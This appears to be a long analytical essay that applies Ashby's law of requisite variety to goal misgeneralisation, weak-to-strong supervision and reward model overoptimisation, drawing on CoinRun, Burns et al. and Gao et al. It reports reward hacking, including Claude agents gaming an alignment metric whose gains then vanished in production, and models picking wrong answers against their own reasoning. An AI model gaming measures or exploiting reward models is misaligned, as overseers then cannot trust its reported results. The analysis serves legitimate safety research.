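Goal misgeneralisation also differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. That reward was also correct, since, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

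### Leaving the reward switched on

Continuing to supply the reward after training may not restore the incubator's loop. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a second character always visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then substituted a character that visited them in the wrong order. The agent could observe its past rewards, but it kept following and losing reward, and did worse than if it had done nothing.

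The agent had the information it needed, much as the capsule has the air temperature, but had not learned to respond to that information. Following had always worked in training, so the agent never needed to stop and explore when the reward turned negative.

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent is still clumsy, chopping faster always earns more reward. Once it becomes skilled, it cuts down nearly all the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave enough of them standing. Ashby would call this regulation by error. His example is a thermostatic water bath that cannot react to an approaching cold flask until the water cools. The delay is acceptable there because the bath can warm the water again. But when Shah and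 colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction, and no later learning could bring them back.

### Why a finer reward would not have helped

A reward model that can't distinguish real court cases from invented ones lacks information about the answers it scores. The CoinRun reward doesn't have this problem, because it distinguishes the coin from the end of the level perfectly when they are in different places.

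| Policy | Reward if the coin is at the end | Reward if the coin is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach the coin** | 10 | 10 |
| **Go right** | 10 | 10 if the coin happens to be in the way, otherwise 0 |

Training used only the middle column. If the designers had replaced the reward with a 16-bit score for how close the agent came to the coin, in every training level that score would also have measured how close it came to the right-hand end. A person scoring every run could not have separated the two policies either, because both deserved a perfect score each time.

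*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this condition in general terms. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, for every distribution of situations used in training, both goals have the same optimal policies. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

If all 100,000 training levels in *CoinRun* were different, they had 16.6 bits of variety, but the position of the coin relative to the end of the level had zero. Ashby would call this a constraint, and he thought that learning depends on constraints. A rat can learn a maze only if the maze keeps the same pattern from day to day. The agent likewise learned a pattern that held in every training level, but the designers did not care about that pattern, and later levels did not share it.

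Ashby's account of design is more helpful here than his law of regulation. He treats designing a machine as selecting it from a set of possible machines, and shows that several partial selections cannot achieve more than their sum. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so someone who makes a 2-bit selection and then a 3-bit selection still needs another 0.7 bits. Something else can supply the rest, as when a couple choosing a car set a price limit, narrow the choice to two models, and then toss a coin.

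In CoinRun, the reward selected policies that reached the end of the level, but did not distinguish between the coin, the wall and the direction as goals. Langosco and colleagues attribute the agent's choice among them to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some rules more readily than others. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward in training had not depended on whether the agent followed colour or shape, and the bias favoured colour. Such a bias can also help the designers, as when a strong model trained on a weak model's labels does better than the weak model. Counting the missing bits does not show which way the bias will go.

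### Moving the coin

More variety was the remedy in this game, as a defender of the law can point out. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that more randomisation reduced it further. At 2%, the incentive to seek the coin was small, because an agent that went right and missed 41% of displaced coins, as in *CoinRun*, would lose an average of only about 0.08 points out of 10 per level.

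But the variety has to be of the right kind. In another maze, the agent learned to look for cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere by then.

Designers can vary a feature only if they have noticed that it might matter. Langosco and colleagues knew about the coin's position because they had fixed it themselves. In another game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When they reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Randomising positions would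 not have corrected this. Position, colour and relative numbers each needed a different variation in the training levels.

Part of the search can be automated. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the policy's worst expected regret, where regret is how far the policy's reward falls short of the best available. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, so a rare level with a displaced coin has little effect. Minimax regret gives that level much more weight if the policy does badly on it. The early results were promising, but the method did not prevent every case of misgeneralisation. Designers would not have to know in advance which levels matter, but the level generator must still be able to produce levels that expose the wrong goal, and the reward must be correct on those levels.

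*CoinRun* presents a different approach, in which an agent kept learning in levels with displaced coins but received no reward information there. This agent went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, but it still needed experience of levels where the coin had moved.

### The answer is always A

Language models can misgeneralise in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When given the expression 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" Every example had included at least one question, so this behaviour was consistent with a goal of always asking something before answering.

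Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning, with the correct answer always at option A. Every reward was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled, and compared them with models trained entirely on shuffled options.

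| Model | Accuracy after shuffled training | Accuracy after "always A" training | Share of A answers after "always A" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 67% | 26% | 99% |
| **Llama 3.1-8B** | 82% | 31% | 94% |

Random guessing would score 25%. For Qwen2.5-3B, another model acting as judge found that in about 66% of cases the model chose a wrong option, usually A, even though its written reasoning supported the right solution. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. Though far apart, both figures show that the model kept some of its mathematical ability while choosing wrong answers, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

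The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems, perhaps because they could already solve most of them and guessing A would have gained them little extra reward. Size alone does not explain the pattern, because the Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment does not show how a leading model would respond to the same training.

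Mishra and colleagues also tried adding variety after the models had learned the shortcut, by training them for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Some recovered almost fully on mathematics. But on 50 questions from other school and college subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. The test is small, but it suggests that correcting the training data this late may not remove the shortcut everywhere. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to a broader effect in which narrow training makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.

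### Targets that move

Ashby's law covers moving targets as well as fixed ones, so it can apply to a coin whose position changes from level to level. When he introduces power amplifiers, Ashby warns that a "constant" outcome can cover many cases that seem to have nothing constant about them. For example, a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. In general, if x has to copy y, the regulator keeps x − y at zero. If x is the agent's position and y is the coin's, reaching the coin is an ordinary regulation problem.

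This answers the objection about movement, but someone still has to choose x − y. In Ashby's scheme, a controller C does this by setting the target that the regulator R must obey. If R is perfect, C can order the outcomes *a*, *b*, *a*, *c* in turn and get them. The designers of CoinRun wanted their agent to get the coin, but it had no input through which they could order this. They could influence its goal only through rewards, which were equally consistent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

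An observer could instead infer the essential variable from the agent's behaviour. In ordinary levels, the agent seems to reduce its distance from the end wall to zero. The wall that it walks through rules this out, so perhaps it keeps its speed to the right above zero. On that description, the agent is a good regulator. Monsters, gaps and unfamiliar layouts are the disturbances, its moves are the responses, and little of the variety in the disturbances affects its progress to the right. The agent therefore satisfies the law of requisite variety even when it misses the coin.

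Ashby could also point to animals, which regulate many things that no designer chose. In his account, natural selection favours organisms that keep their essential variables within the limits they need to survive. But selection, like a reward, can favour a proxy. Langosco and colleagues observe that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

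Ashby starts from the essential variable, so inferring it from behaviour reverses his order. It also can't be inferred reliably from the training levels, because "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" all lead to the same successful run. Even if the designers had written down x − y = 0 at the start, the agent would still have learned to go right.

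## A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

In CoinRun, every reward was correct, but the agent still learned the wrong goal. Conversely, a model trained on labels with many mistakes can end up more accurate than the labels. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of Ashby's law, in which a supervisor's coarse or faulty judgement caps the quality of whatever it supervises.

Ashby gives that reading some support in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where he applies his limit on a regulator's channel capacity to an ecologist. The ecologist can decide to fight viral infections and neglect bacterial ones but cannot increase the total amount of control. If people supervising a very capable model are in the same position, most of what the model does will be outside their control.

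In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied how people might supervise models that outperform them at a task. They could not test this directly, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

### Performance gap recovered

The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model (that is, train it further) on correct labels for part of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
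2. Let the supervisor label the rest of the data, mistakes included, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate how well the student could have done. This is the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues then calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

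A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if every label had been correct. If the supervisor's quality capped the student's, PGR would never rise above 0.

In one of the smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a classifier built on DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The student reached 74.9% accuracy when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, so PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%.

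A model with a higher PGR can still be less accurate. A smaller DINO model had a PGR of about 58%, higher than the larger model's, but its accuracy was lower, at 60.7%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In chess, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two answers a person had preferred. These comparisons came from the data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

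| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Language tasks** | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers |
| **Chess** | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
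| **Reward modelling** | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, so a supervisor's performance is not a strict upper limit on its student's. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, but students did far worse on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

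They did not know why reward modelling was so much harder. Perhaps a pretrained model represents a preference between two chat answers less clearly than, say, whether a film review is positive. The extra training on answers may have helped by making the relevant features more prominent. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it raised PGR to about 30–40%, but finding that moment required correct labels, so the method was not usable in practice.

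The confidence loss works by changing the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's own verdict

The verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% but the student's verdict is yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so training pushes the student towards its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. It also relies on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be yes, which Burns and colleagues had set at half.

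Chess shows another weakness of PGR, which measures a student's improvement over its supervisor. The large models' pretraining data included many chess games, and the models could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse than they had been before, even though they might still beat their supervisors.

### Selecting a rule

Burns and colleagues explain the positive results by the abilities the student already has. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate, through examples, that the student should make this judgement, rather than teach it how. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical theory along the same lines, in which weak supervision elicits features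 from the student's latent knowledge.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the weak labels help bring it out. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels, so the knowledge was not hard to bring out. Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on correct labels. These probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, so the faulty labels had made the correct distinction easier to find inside the model. Full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82%.

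In chess, fine-tuning models on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved their average performance, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Supervision that brings out a model's existing abilities may not give it new ones.

In Ashby's terms, the questions are the disturbances, the student is the regulator R, and the essential variable is whether the student's answers are right. The weak supervisor is closer to the designer who selects R than to either player in the table game. Suppose the student will face a million yes-or-no questions and the supervisor has labelled 10,000 others. The supervisor is choosing among rules that the student could apply to every question. If it had to settle each answer separately, it would need a million bits, and its labels contain at most 10,000, so 99% of the answers would be beyond its control. In a table with a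 column for each rule the student might follow, the column for the correct rule has the outcome "right" in every row. Ashby's minimum on the variety of outcomes requires that no column repeat an outcome, so it doesn't apply here.

Ashby gives a similar example of a water bath that meets one of three disturbances at a time: a draught, sunshine or a cold object. In a year, 400 disturbances might occur in any order, giving 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, or 634 bits. But the right response to each disturbance is the same every time. There are only 27 ways to assign three responses to three disturbances, so selecting the correct assignment takes 4.8 bits. This kind of repetition is a constraint, and Ashby remarks that discovering a constraint may convert "regulation impossible" to "regulation possible", and that this is the only way to do so if the regulator's capacity is fixed.

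Ashby gives an example in which the designer knows very little. The mains voltage supplying someone's electrical apparatus fluctuates hundreds of times a second, far too fast to correct by hand. The owner has a catalogue offering a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. By choosing the stabiliser, a selection that takes 1.6 bits, he gets a steady voltage all year. Ashby says the law forbids creating regulation from nothing but allows it to be supplemented from another source. Here that source was the manufacturer, who had done nearly all the work. Pretraining plays the manufacturer's role for the strong model. The weak labels select from what pretraining has provided, and the result depends on whether that includes the right option.

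In principle, picking one rule from many candidates doesn't need many labels either. Ashby imagines looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. If each yes-or-no answer halves the number of candidates, the search takes about 243 answers. The same number could single out one rule among 10⁷³. If a fifth of the answers are wrong at random, each carries only 0.28 bits, and the search needs at least 870 or so. Real training is much less efficient, but this calculation shows why a few thousand imperfect labels might be enough. The labels must still separate the candidates, which the rewards in CoinRun failed to do.

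### Which mistakes the student copies

The calculation's result depends mostly on the assumption that errors are random. Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. The table shows how often three possible rules would agree with its labels.

| Rule the student might learn | Agreement if errors are random | Agreement if errors follow a learnable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Give the correct answer** | 80% | 80% |
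| **Give the supervisor's answer** | No such rule to learn | 100% |
| **Follow something irrelevant** | 50% | About 50% |

If the weak model's errors are random, the correct rule fits its labels better than anything except memorising them. But if the errors follow a pattern the strong model can learn, copying the weak model fits the labels better than the correct rule does, and more labels make this clearer. Burns and colleagues agree that, given unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning should produce perfect imitation of the weak model and a PGR of 0.

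They tested both cases with simple classifiers on science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student hardly improved on it. When they flipped correct labels at random until accuracy was equally low, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In further tests on the language tasks, they kept the error rate the same but changed which labels were wrong, and PGR varied widely. When the wrong labels were those on the longest questions, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors.

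Even with ordinary weak supervisors, when the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to copy mistakes. The decline sometimes began before the student had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points.

The theory gives the same picture. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), Charikar and colleagues related the student's gain to its misfit, meaning how far it ends up from the labels it trained on. For squared error the relation is

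student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof is essentially geometric. The functions the student could represent form a convex region, one with no dents or holes, that contains the truth. The supervisor's labels lie outside this region, and training moves the student to the point inside it nearest the labels. That point is closer to the truth than the labels are, and the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. If the student can fit the labels perfectly, however, the misfit is zero and the proof guarantees no improvement.

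*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this kind of guarantee to other measures of error and warns against training the student too long on weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its framework, training on biased weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, which is one that converges on the right answer as data accumulate. Collecting more labels is a reasonable response to random noise, but it does not help with this bias.

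Human errors are unlikely to be random. If one reviewer misses a subtle bug because the code looks tidy, the next will probably miss it for the same reason, and a model can easily learn the rule that tidy code is correct. So the pessimists are partly right, but Ashby's count of responses doesn't capture this problem. Two supervisors with the same number of possible labels and the same accuracy can produce very different students if one's errors are more systematic.

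### Why supervising a superhuman model may be harder

Burns and colleagues raise one objection to their own results, which is that their students were probably bad at imitating their supervisors. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This encouraging pattern may not hold for future models because of differences in pretraining. The students had no particular reason to learn what errors a small language model makes, whereas a future model pretrained on human writing will learn a great deal about the errors people make. In terms of Ashby's catalogue, "what a person would say" will be a prominent item, along with "what is true".

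To see how much this might matter, Burns and colleagues ran a deliberately extreme test. They kept the labels the same but added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's verdict, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

The abilities these tasks require may also have been unusually easy to elicit. The internet contains plenty of science questions with answers and arguments about right and wrong, so the student had probably seen people do these tasks well. Nobody has written out superhuman judgements for a model to read. The DINO experiment partly answers this objection, since that model had seen no classification labels and still recovered 41.5% of the gap. But recognising objects in photographs is easy for people, and very different from judging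 a million lines of code that no person can follow.

The confidence loss helps when the student's inclination is better than the supervisor's label, as it usually was on these datasets. If the student were strongly inclined towards the wrong rule, the same loss would strengthen that inclination even where the supervisor's labels were correct.

### Newer methods and automated researchers

Much of the later work is about deciding which weak labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises checking whether the strong model can already answer correctly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses weak supervisors labelling unfamiliar data, and has the strong model learn during training how much weight to give each of several supervisors. *Trust Functions* estimates a label's reliability from the weak model's internal representations,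 and notes that a gap between weak supervision and correct labels has persisted in earlier work. All three add a source of selection besides the labels, as Ashby would have recommended.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a 2026 study, used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, both open models from the Qwen family. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the nine agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6 and had a shared forum and an evaluation server.

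There are good reasons to doubt that 0.97 means a strong model loses almost nothing by learning from a weak supervisor. Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways its researchers had not anticipated, and The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production.

The evaluation server is a further difficulty because it needs correct answers to calculate PGR. The agents could learn something from each score about which methods led to correct answers, and choose their next experiment accordingly. Correct labels therefore helped to select the method, even though the student trained only on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, since they checked their methods against correct labels many times but kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside until the end. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such server for the questions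 that matter most, and would have to hope that a method selected on questions they can check also works on the ones they can't.

PGR is also an average over a fixed set of test questions. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences, but they did not optimize a policy against any of them. They left for future work whether a reward model learned from weak labels would be robust to that optimization.

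## A language model optimised against a fixed reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised increasingly hard against an ordinary reward model. Their models, from the GPT-3 series, are small by present standards, but researchers still use the paper's curves as a starting point.

### A gold scorer in place of people

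Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true reward, which would normally mean paying people to judge a very large number of answers. Gao and colleagues instead defined the true reward as the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

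They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, they generated n answers to a prompt and kept the answer the proxy scored highest, which left the policy's weights unchanged. They ran reinforcement learning mostly without a KL penalty. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

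One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold scores are evidently unreliable for riddles too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

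### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far optimisation had gone. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), so choosing the best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. If G(d) is the average gold score, with the starting policy at zero, the curves that fitted best were

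best-of-n: G(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Slope** | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| **Distance d at the peak** | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| **Gold score at the peak** | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| **Distance at which the gain is gone** | α/β | e^(α/β) |

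If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 candidates. The whole gain would be gone at d = 4. In general, best-of-n loses everything at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

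Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

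### Larger proxies, more data and a larger policy

The gold score peaked higher with a larger proxy. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for proxies of every size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons made a large difference, but going through the same ones four times had no effect.

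Requisite variety does not easily explain these overoptimisation results. A proxy with 3 million parameters and one with 3 billion both return a single number, so they have the same variety of responses, yet the larger one withstands much more optimisation. Requisite variety also implies that a larger policy, which can presumably behave in more ways, should be harder to regulate. But when Gao and colleagues compared a policy of 6 billion parameters with the usual one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tried only those two sizes, so this is weak evidence against the variety explanation.

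They did consider why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An answer whose proxy score is c points above average then has an expected true reward that is above average by

c · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, so the true reward never falls. It can fall only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think that failures of this kind account for most of β. They also think their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves might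 not hold for models that can.

### One wrong score in a thousand

Even rare errors can produce a rise and fall like this. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a scorer rates 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right. The other 1 in 1,000 is worthless, but the scorer rates it above 1. A sample of n answers contains at least one overrated answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and best-of-n then picks an overrated one. Otherwise it picks the best answer in the sample, which has an average quality of n/(n + 1).

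| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of an overrated answer | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| **30** | 2.4 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| **100** | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| **1,000** | 5.9 | 63% | 0.37 |
| **10,000** | 8.2 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The scorer has the same range of scores and makes the same mistakes in every row, so its variety has not changed. However, the distribution of answers on which its judgement matters has changed. A mistake gets through once in a thousand times with one candidate and almost every time with 10,000.

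A test on random pairs of answers would hardly reveal the problem. Only about 0.2% of them would include an overrated answer, so the scorer would judge at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. Yet with 10,000 candidates the regret, or shortfall from the best available result, is about as large as it can be. A reward model can therefore have low training error and still lead to high regret, which is the subject of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it does so on the optimised policy's answers.

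The entropy version of Ashby's law misleadingly suggests that optimisation makes control easier here. If the starting model gives every possible answer with equal probability, the KL divergence equals the reduction in the entropy of the answers. With 10,000 candidates, that is 8.2 nats, or 11.8 bits. If the answers are the disturbances, they have become much less varied, while the scorer can still give as many different scores as before. The law's minimum for the variety of outcomes therefore falls, and the outcomes do become less varied, because nearly all of them are worthless.

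### When the errors can be enormous

A developer who knew about the overrated answers in this example could stop at 30 candidates. Developers usually know much less, and hope that a KL penalty will keep the policy close enough to its starting point to be safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when that hope is justified. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and find that the answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

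e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

which means that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily low KL divergence from the starting policy. A policy can achieve this by getting enormous scores on very rare occasions. If the starting policy scores above s with probability q, raising that probability to a adds roughly a · log(a/q) nats of KL divergence and at least about a · s to the average score. In both rows below, a · s is 10.

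| Share of outputs (a) | Score (s) | Cost if scores above s have probability 1/s² (heavy tail) | Cost if they have probability e^(−s) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1,000 | 0.09 nats | 10 nats |
| **0.001%** | 1,000,000 | 0.00016 nats | 10 nats |

When the reward model's error X is heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high average score from the reward model with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting model. That policy behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time, so if the true reward V is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit.

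To see which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above average, but the starting model was very unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of 13 nats from the starting model and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

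The theorem describes a danger that these reward models probably did not pose. It also proves only that such policies exist, not that training would find them, and capping the reward rules them out. But the reassuring result assumes independent errors, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is realistic. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot fully explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far. Variety does not predict any of this, because two scorers with the same number of possible scores can have very different tails.

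### Ashby's reply about opponents

A policy in training is more like an opponent than a gust of wind, but Ashby's argument allows for both. In his table game, the disturbance D is already a player, and in the version that the regulator R always wins, it doesn't matter whether D chooses at random or tries hard to win.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby says outright that his table of outcomes is identical with the pay-off matrix of game theory, the grid that shows what each combination of moves is worth. He also considers contests that take many moves. A predator attacks, its prey parries, and the struggle continues as

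D₁, R₁, D₂, R₂, D₃, R₃, …

Ashby treats the whole attack as a single disturbance and the whole defence as a single response. If the predator has ten options at each of three turns, there are 1,000 possible attacks, and the law applies to them as it did to the table with three rows.

Ashby's players can also learn. An umpire pays them according to the result of each play, and a player keeps the same strategy if satisfied with the payment and otherwise tries another. Ashby regards inborn traits as strategies that have proved satisfactory over centuries of competition. His example is "Grow teeth", which he says many species have found to be a good opening.

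The presence of an opponent therefore does not by itself refute the law. The analogy breaks down more narrowly, because Ashby's law covers the number of responses available to R, not how often R gives the wrong one or how that rate changes when something searches for the rows in which R goes wrong. The scorer in the one-in-a-thousand example could have given every worthless answer the correct score of zero, but it did not. The entropy version of the law does account for frequencies, but, like the good regulator theorem, it treats them as given, whereas a search changes them.

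A fixed reward model is also a poor match for Ashby's learning players, because it cannot change its responses after a loss, whereas a mouse that survives a bite can try something else next time. Whenever the training algorithm moves the policy towards an overrated answer, the proxy reward increases, but the reward model is not updated to correct the error.

### More judges and more cautious scores

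If mistakes are the problem, developers need a scorer whose mistakes are harder to exploit, and extra responses are beside the point. A popular approach is to average the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much this helps. If J judges each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of their average score has variance

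v = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.55σ². That is higher than it would be with two independent judges, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ². By Ashby's count, though, ten 16-bit scores have 160 bits of variety, ten times as much as one judge's score.

Afrin and Shihab also show that the expected regret of choosing the best of n candidates is at most 2√(2v · log n) if very large errors are rare enough. In this example, going from one judge to ten lowers the limit by 26%, but going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by 41%, which more than cancels the improvement.

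Disagreement between the judges can reveal errors that only some of them make, but not errors that they all share. If every judge overrates confident prose by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if confident prose really were one point better. Only a check from outside the ensemble, such as a program that tests the answer, can distinguish these two cases.

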